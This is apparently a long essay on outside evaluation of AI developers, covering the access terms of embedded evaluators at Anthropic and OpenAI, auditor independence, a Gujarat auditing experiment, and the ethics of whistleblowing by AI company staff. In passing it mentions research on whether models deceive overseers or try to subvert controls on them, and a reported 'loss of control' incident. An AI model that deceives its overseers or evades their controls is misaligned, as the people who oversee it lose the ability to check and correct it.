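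METR's current arrangement with Anthropic is closer to what METR had asked for. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

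That same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

These terms are good on access and publication but weaker on how the examiner is chosen. Anthropic picked METR, and no law obliges it to keep METR on. Anthropic likened the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but those banks don't select their inspectors.

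METR's terms are also the best of the three tiers Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, if SecureBio found a serious mistake in that chapter, it would need Anthropic's permission to tell the public. Restrictions make some sense for biological weapons, where the evidence for a finding may itself be dangerous, but they would make less sense for a bare statement that the chapter was wrong.

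### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four "assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them, has the longest engagement among those with a published length. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team can see training data, code, some training records and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI may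 withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

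Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

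The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Material on agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, selected evaluations and related records |
| What the developer can redact | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
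| Further limits on publication | No veto over findings | Staff statements need attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
| Can it discuss the limits publicly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could block a public warning when it would be most useful. If Larkfield's evaluator had Transluce's terms, it couldn't publish its result on network attacks during the nine days before the release, though it could report the result to a committee of the board. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee OpenAI should learn about a dangerous unreleased model even if the public doesn't.

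METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than METR proposed, which included analysing internal incidents. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and it sets its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the one thing the FRONTIER Act's annual auditor would have to check.

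Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. This response is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI is giving these four organisations more access than outsiders usually get, but much less than Altman promised.

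Formal terms may also matter less than whether employees dare to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. An approved employee who believes Balesni's account will probably choose their words carefully when Apollo asks questions.

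### Money, renewal and staff who change sides

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises more questions about money than the others do. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work, and will fund that work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Several evaluators objected in an open letter to embedding any organisation that does other substantial business with the developer it examines, according to Tom's Guide.

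The letter's argument is a good one. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from assessing a developer and $50 million from selling that developer's products. Even if the assessment fee doesn't depend on the result, the evaluator has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the developer, because it could lose the $50 million. Anthropic's draft federal bill would bar payment that depends on the result, but such a rule wouldn't affect the larger sum unless it also covered other business.

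The nonprofits have less of this problem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less dependent on developers' money and more dependent on its donors. A developer that disliked a METR report might object that people who worry about AI paid for it. The objection would have some merit if donors could influence individual findings, so evaluators should publish their donors as well as their clients.

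Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work that makes OpenAI's models safer, but it looks more like a technical adviser than an auditor, and a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a strong reason not to upset that developer.

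Because the OpenAI pilots are so short, these evaluators have less reason to fear early termination than non-renewal. Transluce's six-week pilot begins in early December, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its criticisms of OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI for better access. Transluce has said in advance what it will disclose, which would make a suspiciously mild report easier to notice but doesn't remove the pressure to soften its criticism.

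Staff movement between developers and evaluators is harder to assess. There are few safety researchers, and those who understand a developer's systems best have often worked there or might want to. An evaluator who hopes to work at Larkfield has a reason to judge it leniently, and one who has just left may be judging their own past work. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors have a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", the usual remedy. In a field this small, long cooling-off periods exclude some of the people most able to spot a problem.

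### AI Assurance Levels

Evaluators and developers have no agreed way to describe how much trust a given assessment deserves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose one. They set out four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much an auditor has to take the developer's word for:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and relies heavily on information from the company. The authors considered this the peak of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
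- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it looks at risk across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** is continuous, and would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. It isn't feasible yet either.

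METR's 2025 review fits AAL-1 well. Its later access at Anthropic is probably nearer to AAL-2. OpenAI's pilots examine some matters in depth, but each covers only a narrow set of questions, so they don't provide the company-wide view AAL-2 requires.

These levels show how much an audit could have found, but an auditor also has to be willing to report it. Brundage and colleagues add conditions for independence. Auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships. Terms of engagement should be standard, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People who move between industry and auditing, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain from more auditing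 but would also have to meet these conditions.

An outside examiner can be fully independent of a developer yet have no access to its systems. The Nightingale Collective needed nobody's permission to publish its report on the German wiki, but it had no access to OpenAI's systems and could use only what the agents had left in public view.

Developers tend to describe outside testing more modestly than Brundage and colleagues do. OpenAI has written that it lets outside teams apply their own methods to questions about particular capabilities, and that their results supplement its internal evaluations. Such testing can improve a safety assessment, but it doesn't check whether the company's public statements are true, which is the main purpose of an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

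### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose and paid its auditors

Much of the argument about independence rests on the assumption that auditors go easy on the companies that choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested this assumption.

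Factories in Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their emissions for the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements
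- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditing firms reported more accurately under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

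This is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can ruin an audit. It is weaker evidence about which reform to copy, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Random assignment alone might have produced most of the improvement, or it might have achieved little without the threat of a re-check.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool should partly carry over to AI. Random assignment would break the link between an auditor's verdict and its next contract, even if there were only four or five qualified auditors. It would work badly for specialised jobs, since Goodfire, an interpretability company, would be a poor choice to review a chapter on biological weapons. A central pool seems easier to copy. Developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would then pay the auditors.

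Re-checks are possible too, but they would need more care than in Gujarat. Larkfield's evaluator saw the model break into a network in four of ten attempts. If 40% is the model's true success rate, a second evaluator who honestly ran another ten attempts would have about a one in three chance of seeing two or fewer successes, or six or more. It would be unfair to accuse the first evaluator of false reporting on that basis. A re-checker would have to run many more attempts or examine the first evaluator's logs, and the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model.

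Other differences limit the comparison. Gujarat had a numerical legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it, whereas AI developers mostly write their own standards. Gujarat's auditors were also inventing readings they could have taken honestly. The documented complaints about AI evaluation are mostly about what developers let evaluators see and publish, and a central pool wouldn't, for example, have given Apollo access to OpenAI's Slack.

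### Would a duty to report make developers less candid?

An AI review depends on the developer's cooperation much more than an emissions test does, because a smokestack emits the same smoke whether or not the plant manager trusts the auditor. For example, when METR and Anthropic discussed training pressure, Anthropic's first answer was wrong, or at least too confident. METR could correct it only because Anthropic looked again and admitted what it found. If METR had been legally required to report serious findings to a regulator, Anthropic's lawyers might have stuck with the first answer.

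Developers could respond to such a duty by giving guarded answers that a lawyer has checked, by narrowing the scope of the evaluation so that Larkfield's evaluator never gets to run the network simulation, or by no longer inviting evaluators in. METR has said that developers' willingness to share access and information is a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise, which lends some support to this worry.

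Developers also have reasons beyond trade secrets to be cautious. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers may well wonder whether an evaluator's notes will be used in the next lawsuit.

The 2026 arrangements give some evidence against the idea that developers are more secretive with evaluators who are free to report. METR has the deepest access of any evaluator described here and some of the strongest publication rights, while the assessors at OpenAI have less of both. But this compares only two companies, and the most likely explanation is that a more open developer grants more of both. None of these evaluators has a legal duty to report to a regulator, so the comparison is weak evidence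 of what such a duty would do.

The form of the duty probably makes a large difference. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't expose trade secrets to competitors, the fear that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly raised in their negotiations, but it does reach an official who can act on it. A confidential duty should therefore reduce candour about technical methods less than a duty to publish would. But it would perhaps reduce candour just as much about dangers that could delay a release, which are the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

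The value of a developer's candour also depends on what the evaluator can do with the information. Under the nondisclosure agreements of METR's early work, a developer could in principle have been completely frank and left the public no better informed. The benefit would have come entirely through the developer's own decisions. That may be enough for an adviser such as Goodfire, whose purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. But an auditor is supposed to let other people check the developer, and information it can never share doesn't help them do that.

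### Can the law make access compulsory?

The FRONTIER Act would stop the largest developers from refusing access to outsiders by requiring them to retain an IVO. Larkfield then couldn't avoid the duty to report by inviting nobody in. Compulsory access would also stop a developer from competing on secrecy, since its rivals would have to give access too.

This addresses the threat of outright refusal fairly well but does much less about guarded cooperation. A law can make Larkfield hand over a test log, but the auditor has to know that the log exists. Auditors often learn such things from employees, and no statute can make employees volunteer a suspicion. Von Arx made a related point about interviews, which she said "help you find your blind spots". If employees expected every remark to reach a regulator, some would write down and say less, while others might say more because they could finally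 tell someone able to act. There is no good evidence yet on which reaction would dominate.

Compulsory access also forces a developer to trust the auditor's security. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) also describes its six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group within the organisation. Still, an auditor with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to steal from all of them. On-site work on the developer's own hardware, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, reduces this risk but lets the developer watch what the auditor looks at.

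Even under a compulsory scheme, a company below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for an IVO could choose whether to admit evaluators. If the law also required those evaluators to report their findings, the company could avoid disclosure by admitting none, and outsiders would then know less about it than they do now.

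## What do employees owe their employer, and when should they speak out?

A developer can turn evaluators away, but it needs employees to build a model, and they see the test results even when outsiders don't. Employees are also paid by the developer and have usually signed a confidentiality agreement. If Larkfield's researcher takes her finding to an outsider, she seems to let someone down in a way that an auditor doing its job does not.

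Philosophers have debated these questions under the name of whistleblowing since around 1980. *Whistleblowing*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, describes a whistleblower as someone who passes on what she justifiably believes to be serious wrongdoing in her own organisation, to a person she isn't authorised to contact, in the hope of stopping it. A safety finding by an AI company's employee may involve no wrongdoing, which is a problem for several theories of whistleblowing.

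### Is disclosure disloyal?

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. She thought whistleblowing was often justified, but that it involved dissent, accusation and a breach of loyalty, and she drew advice from each. A dissenter should get her facts right. Someone who accuses particular people should treat them fairly and examine her own motives. And because a whistleblower owes something to her colleagues and employer, she should go outside the organisation only when other routes have failed or there is no time to try them.

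Philosophers call an act of this kind a pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a real reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, reviews why leaking government secrets is thought to be wrong in this way. Officials promise confidentiality, and a leaker also takes a decision that belongs to the voters' elected representatives. A Larkfield researcher makes a similar promise, but nobody elected the executives who decide what the company keeps secret, so she usurps no democratic authority by overriding them. Other things being equal, her disclosure should be easier to justify than a civil servant's.

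Ronald Duska, a business ethicist, argued in 1985 that employees owe their company no such loyalty. As *Loyalty in business?* (Corvino, 2002) explains, he held that people owe loyalty only where a relationship calls on them to make sacrifices and expect nothing back, and that employment makes no such demand. The employee works for pay, and the company keeps her as long as she is useful. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Duska thought this left the whistleblower with only one conflict, between what she owes society and what she owes herself, since she can expect reprisals.

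Duska's first premise seems too strict, because few friendships would satisfy it. Even if he is right that nobody can owe loyalty to a company, Larkfield's researcher may still have obligations under the confidentiality agreement she signed and to the colleagues who trusted her.

Larmer (1992) accepted that employees can owe loyalty but argued that disclosure is entirely compatible with it. Being loyal to someone means caring about their real interests, and doing serious wrong is not in anyone's real interest. On this view, an employee who stops Larkfield from releasing a dangerous model may be acting loyally, even if Larkfield resents it. The argument works better for people than for companies. A friend who cheats may damage his character even if nobody catches him, but a company can profit from a wrong and suffer nothing. It is also hard to argue that a disclosure serves Larkfield's interests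 if it bankrupts the company.

A more modest position keeps the plausible part of Bok's view. Ewin holds in *Corporate Loyalty* that disloyalty is always a vice, although loyalty is not always a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the object of loyalty can forfeit it through serious failure. On this view, the researcher starts with some loyalty to Larkfield, but Larkfield can forfeit it, for instance by publishing a risk report that its managers know is false.

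Łaguna (2021), in *Employee Loyalty in Relation to the Whistleblower Directive*, argues that an employee's duty of loyalty covers only the employer's lawful actions. This draws a clear line for how serious a failure must be to justify speaking out, but it would give little help to an employee of an AI company, since releasing a dangerous model may be lawful.

### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, another business ethicist, gave the best-known answer to when an employee should speak out. He developed it from the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. He set five conditions, and holds that an employee may go public if the first three are met and must do so if all five are.

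1. The company, through a product or policy, will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern known.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has exhausted the other internal routes, going to the board if necessary and possible.
4. She has, or can get at, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and that the danger is serious and likely.
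5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

These conditions fit a car with a faulty fuel tank better than an AI model, because nobody can say that Larkfield's model *will* do harm, only that it might. One could weigh the harm by its probability. A 1% chance of an attack that causes $5 billion of damage is an expected loss of $50 million, which is considerable by most standards. But AI researchers disagree enormously about such probabilities, and someone who thinks advanced AI has a fair chance of killing everyone could say that almost any finding meets the first condition. It would be better to ask how much this finding should raise an informed person's estimate of the risk. The network result should raise it a good deal, because Larkfield has told people that the model can't do this.

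The internal steps take time, and Larkfield's release is nine days away. The company also learns from them who is worried, so it will suspect the researcher first if the story later appears in a newspaper. In the university lecture notes *Whistleblowing*, Jones excuses an employee from reporting internally if she is reasonably certain that the company won't act. That exception seems right, and it should also cover cases where there is no time. Still, internal questions sometimes work. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure after METR asked for details, and an employee's question might have prompted the same correction.

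The requirement for evidence is harder to meet. The test logs are confidential, and copying them to a personal drive could breach the researcher's contract and might spread details of a working attack. But De George requires only that she have access to the evidence, so she could tell an official exactly which log to request. That would help a journalist much less, because a journalist can't compel Larkfield to hand it over. An impartial observer might also need help to understand why four successes in ten simulated attempts are alarming.

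The last condition is the most doubtful. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model, but it isn't law. A newspaper story might delay the release, or Larkfield might call the result preliminary and go ahead. So De George's conditions probably permit the researcher to disclose once she has tried the internal routes, but they seldom oblige her to.

The duty is therefore weakest where nobody can act on a warning, which is also where the public has least protection. Legislators could strengthen this moral duty without making it a legal one. If they set up a regulator that could understand a test log and delay a release, and protected the people who reported to it, more employees would meet the fifth condition.

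### Davis on complicity

According to Ethics Sage, De George's conditions rest on the idea that people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so with little harm to themselves. Davis (1996) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this does not match the facts, because whistleblowers usually suffer heavily for speaking out and rarely prevent the harm they complain about. Some also reveal wrongs, such as overcharging, that injure nobody.

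Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against the launch the night before it, but his managers overruled him. He later testified before the presidential commission on the disaster. His testimony came too late to save the seven astronauts who died, yet it seems wrong to say that he had no obligation to give it. Davis argues that if Boisjoly had stayed silent, he would have let his work contribute to a misleading account of what had happened.

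On Davis's theory, the obligation comes from complicity in wrongdoing and doesn't depend on the power to prevent harm. An employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The obligation holds even if she is unlikely to succeed or would suffer for it.

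Under this theory, colleagues with the same information can have different duties. Suppose one Larkfield employee trained the model to find weaknesses in networks, and another, who works on billing, heard about the test result over lunch. If Larkfield releases the model under a false safety claim, the first employee must speak out because her work helps make the model dangerous. She would still have that duty if she resigned, because the model would still contain her work. The billing employee contributes almost nothing to the danger, so she may speak out but doesn't have to. The head of safety is in the worst position because he signed the false claim.

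*Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) independently supports grading responsibility this way. It argues that members of a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract unjust practices, and that people who contribute in different roles bear different degrees of responsibility.

But complicity can't be the only basis for a duty to speak out. Suppose the billing employee is the only person willing to talk, and a phone call from her would probably prevent a serious attack. It would be strange to say she has no duty to call because she never worked on the model. De George's approach handles this case better.

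Davis's theory also requires wrongdoing, and it is not wrongdoing for a model to have a dangerous ability. A developer might discover such an ability, restrict the model and do nothing wrong. Its staff would then have no complicity to avoid by speaking out, even if a government urgently needed to know that such models were now possible.

His requirement that the beliefs be true also creates a practical problem. Before she speaks, the researcher can know that her belief is justified, but she may not find out whether it is true until much later, so she can't be sure whether she has the obligation. Laws that protect disclosures based on a reasonable belief avoid this problem.

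The two theories are more useful together than as alternatives. Anyone who can prevent harm by speaking out has a reason to do so. People who are complicit in the harm have a further reason, strong enough to justify asking them to sacrifice more.

### Moral duties and legal duties

Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, reject the picture of the lone dissenter that both theories rely on. They hold that the duty belongs to an organisation's practices of public accountability, and that an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains that, on this view, an organisation is a system of connected roles that works only if people do their parts, so one person's wrongdoing threatens the whole. Colleagues who report it help the organisation correct itself, as an internal investigator does when she reports corruption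 as part of her job.

This describes some work at AI developers well. Larkfield employs people to find out what its model can do, and one of them who hides a bad result has failed at that job, regardless of her views on loyalty.

Jing objects that the account relies on organisations that are already open and mostly well behaved. If wrongdoing is systematic, there may be no honest procedure to take part in. A developer also writes its own job descriptions, so it could tell its testers that their responsibility ends when they send a result to the head of safety. A duty that came entirely from their role would then end there too.

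Wim Vandekerckhove and Eva Tsahuridu make a different objection in *Risky Rescues and the Duty to Blow the Whistle* (2010), which compares whistleblowing to a dangerous rescue. We admire a stranger who swims into a strong current to save a child, but we don't normally say that everyone on the beach had to do it. Vermont is unusual among American states in requiring bystanders to help a person in grave danger, but even there the duty applies only if they can do so without endangering themselves. An employee who might lose her career, her savings and her right to stay in the country cannot speak out without putting herself at risk.

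The comparison is good, but it doesn't rule out Ceva and Bocchiola's point. A lifeguard has to enter the water in conditions that would excuse a tourist from doing so, because she accepted the job, the pay and the training. A head of safety is more like the lifeguard than the tourist. Laws against retaliation can also make speaking out safer.

Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu accept that a moral duty to prevent harm may be defensible, but they mainly object to making it law. One can agree with that objection and still think that Larkfield's researcher ought to speak. A friend judging her conduct could consider her visa, her children and how sure she was. A court penalizing silence would need a rule that fits everyone, and evidence of what she knew and when. It would also have to decide whether the contractor who read one strange transcript knew about a danger. A company could also use such a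 law to blame junior staff for failing to report a problem that its executives had created.

Even a law that only protects whistleblowers can affect the ethics of loyalty. *Whistleblowing in a changing legal climate* (Lewis, 2011) argues that employment protection for whistleblowers has implications for how we should view trust and loyalty at work. An employer can hardly call a report a betrayal if the law expressly entitles the employee to make it.

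### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

The best-documented AI case began when Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI for life. He had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams and announced his departure in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had not signed. He believed that refusing had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The press valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

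The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders at AI companies find advice, quotes Kokotajlo's reason in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*: "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so he had not disclosed a safety finding in the sense used here. He had risked a fortune to stay free to criticize the company later, which none of De George's conditions would have obliged him to do.

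On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause from its standard agreements and to release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Altman said he hadn't known that the agreements let the company take equity back. Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions.

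The agreements also forbade signers to mention that the agreements existed, so outsiders could infer nothing from a signer's silence. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, more than 500 people may have signed, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them from the agreements.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and asked developers for four commitments:

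- not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism over risks
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The signatories' position on internal reports was close to De George's, but it depended on what the developer had set up. Once a developer had created an anonymous process that reached the board, regulators and an independent expert body, they accepted that staff should start there. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public. This condition is sensible because it gives the developer a reason to build a channel that employees would trust. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April.

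Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI was anonymous. At least three of the named signatories have continued to work in AI since signing. Neel Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind when he signed, still works there and leads a research team. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI, now work at Anthropic.

### The executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

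OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies this. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give both accounts in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and point out that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

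The timing doesn't show whether she lost her job because she objected. A company that wanted to punish a critic might look for a pretext soon after she spoke up, but a real complaint about her conduct could also have arrived in the same month. The truth may have little effect on what the remaining employees conclude. They know that she objected and then lost her job, and those who suspect a pretext will be more careful about objecting. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI that October left the same uncertainty.

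### What happened to the people in AIWI's case studies

The fullest public collection of whistleblower cases comes from AIWI, which worked on it with Blueprint for Free Speech, another organisation that supports whistleblowers. AIWI found more than 70 cases related to AI safety or major technology companies. It has published 22 of them, six with named people and 16 with anonymous sources, and plans to add more.

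| Person | Concern | Outcome, by AIWI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | A censored search engine that Google was building for China | Resigned after about a month of seeking answers internally; Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru | Google executives' decision to block a paper on the risks of language models | Lost her job; Google reorganised its AI ethics work |
| Frances Haugen | Harm that Facebook knew its products caused | Her testimony influenced EU and UK law |
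| Lukasz Krupski | Safety at Tesla, including its Autopilot feature | Won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed; his reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones | Violent and sexual images from Microsoft's image generator | Still works at Microsoft, which updated some safety features |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the letter's other signatories | Risks of advanced AI and agreements that kept staff silent | Helped prompt whistleblower provisions in SB 53 and a federal bill |

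Three of the six have founded organisations that now work on AI accountability. AIWI cautions that the direct effect of Kokotajlo's case on legislation is unknown.

AIWI also reports that all six cases had some effect on the company. But it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and a disclosure that attracted no scrutiny would have been unlikely to enter the collection. The figure is therefore a poor guide to an employee's own chance of success. The cases also don't clearly support the claim, in AIWI's announcement of the collection, that people tried internal channels first. AIWI's listings show this for four of the six cases and give only external channels for Haugen and for Kokotajlo's group.

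The collection relies on public information. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment, though not all replied, and it did not contact the companies. Its reports of what happened to individuals are therefore probably more reliable than its explanations of why companies acted as they did.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of which AIWI judged to concern AI safety. Some are clearly safety findings. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. A Meta employee revealed an internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

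Other cases fit less well. One is about slow progress on OpenAI's data centres, and in four of the 16, some or all of the sources were government officials or nonprofit leaders, not AI company staff. AIWI doesn't report what happened to most of the anonymous employees, and doing so would probably help their employers identify them. There is some reason to worry about this, since a single anonymous source said that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to find out who had access to leaked information.

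AIWI notes that the anonymous cases from one year outnumber the named cases from almost a decade. This is weak evidence that more people are choosing anonymity, because AIWI selected the cases in both groups.

Like any collection of disclosures, AIWI's 22 cases can't show how many employees had serious findings and kept quiet. They also don't give a count of those who spoke, since one case rests on a single source and another on more than 30 xAI workers. To estimate how often employees speak out, researchers would need to identify a group of people who held a finding, perhaps through a confidential survey of safety staff, and ask what they did.

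### Colleagues, the safety mission and equity

Loyalty to the company may matter less to AI staff than their ties to colleagues. Larkfield's researcher might care little about the firm but a lot about the head of safety, who hired her and whose career her report could end. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025, according to AIWI, so an anonymous complaint from one of them would have left few suspects. But colleagues can also make it easier to speak out. The "Right to Warn" signatories and the xAI workers acted in groups, which spread the blame and showed that the concern wasn't one person's grudge.

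Many safety researchers also feel bound to the mission of making AI safe. *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty* (Uys and Senekal, 2008) would not call this loyalty, since it holds that people can be loyal only to other people or groups, never to principles. The distinction is useful here because a developer can present loyalty to the company as commitment to the mission. An employee who believes her company is the most careful one may keep quiet about its failings to avoid helping a less careful rival, or to stay and influence the next model. These are sometimes good reasons, but she could give them before every release, so she should ask whether she would want a rival's employee to disclose the same result.

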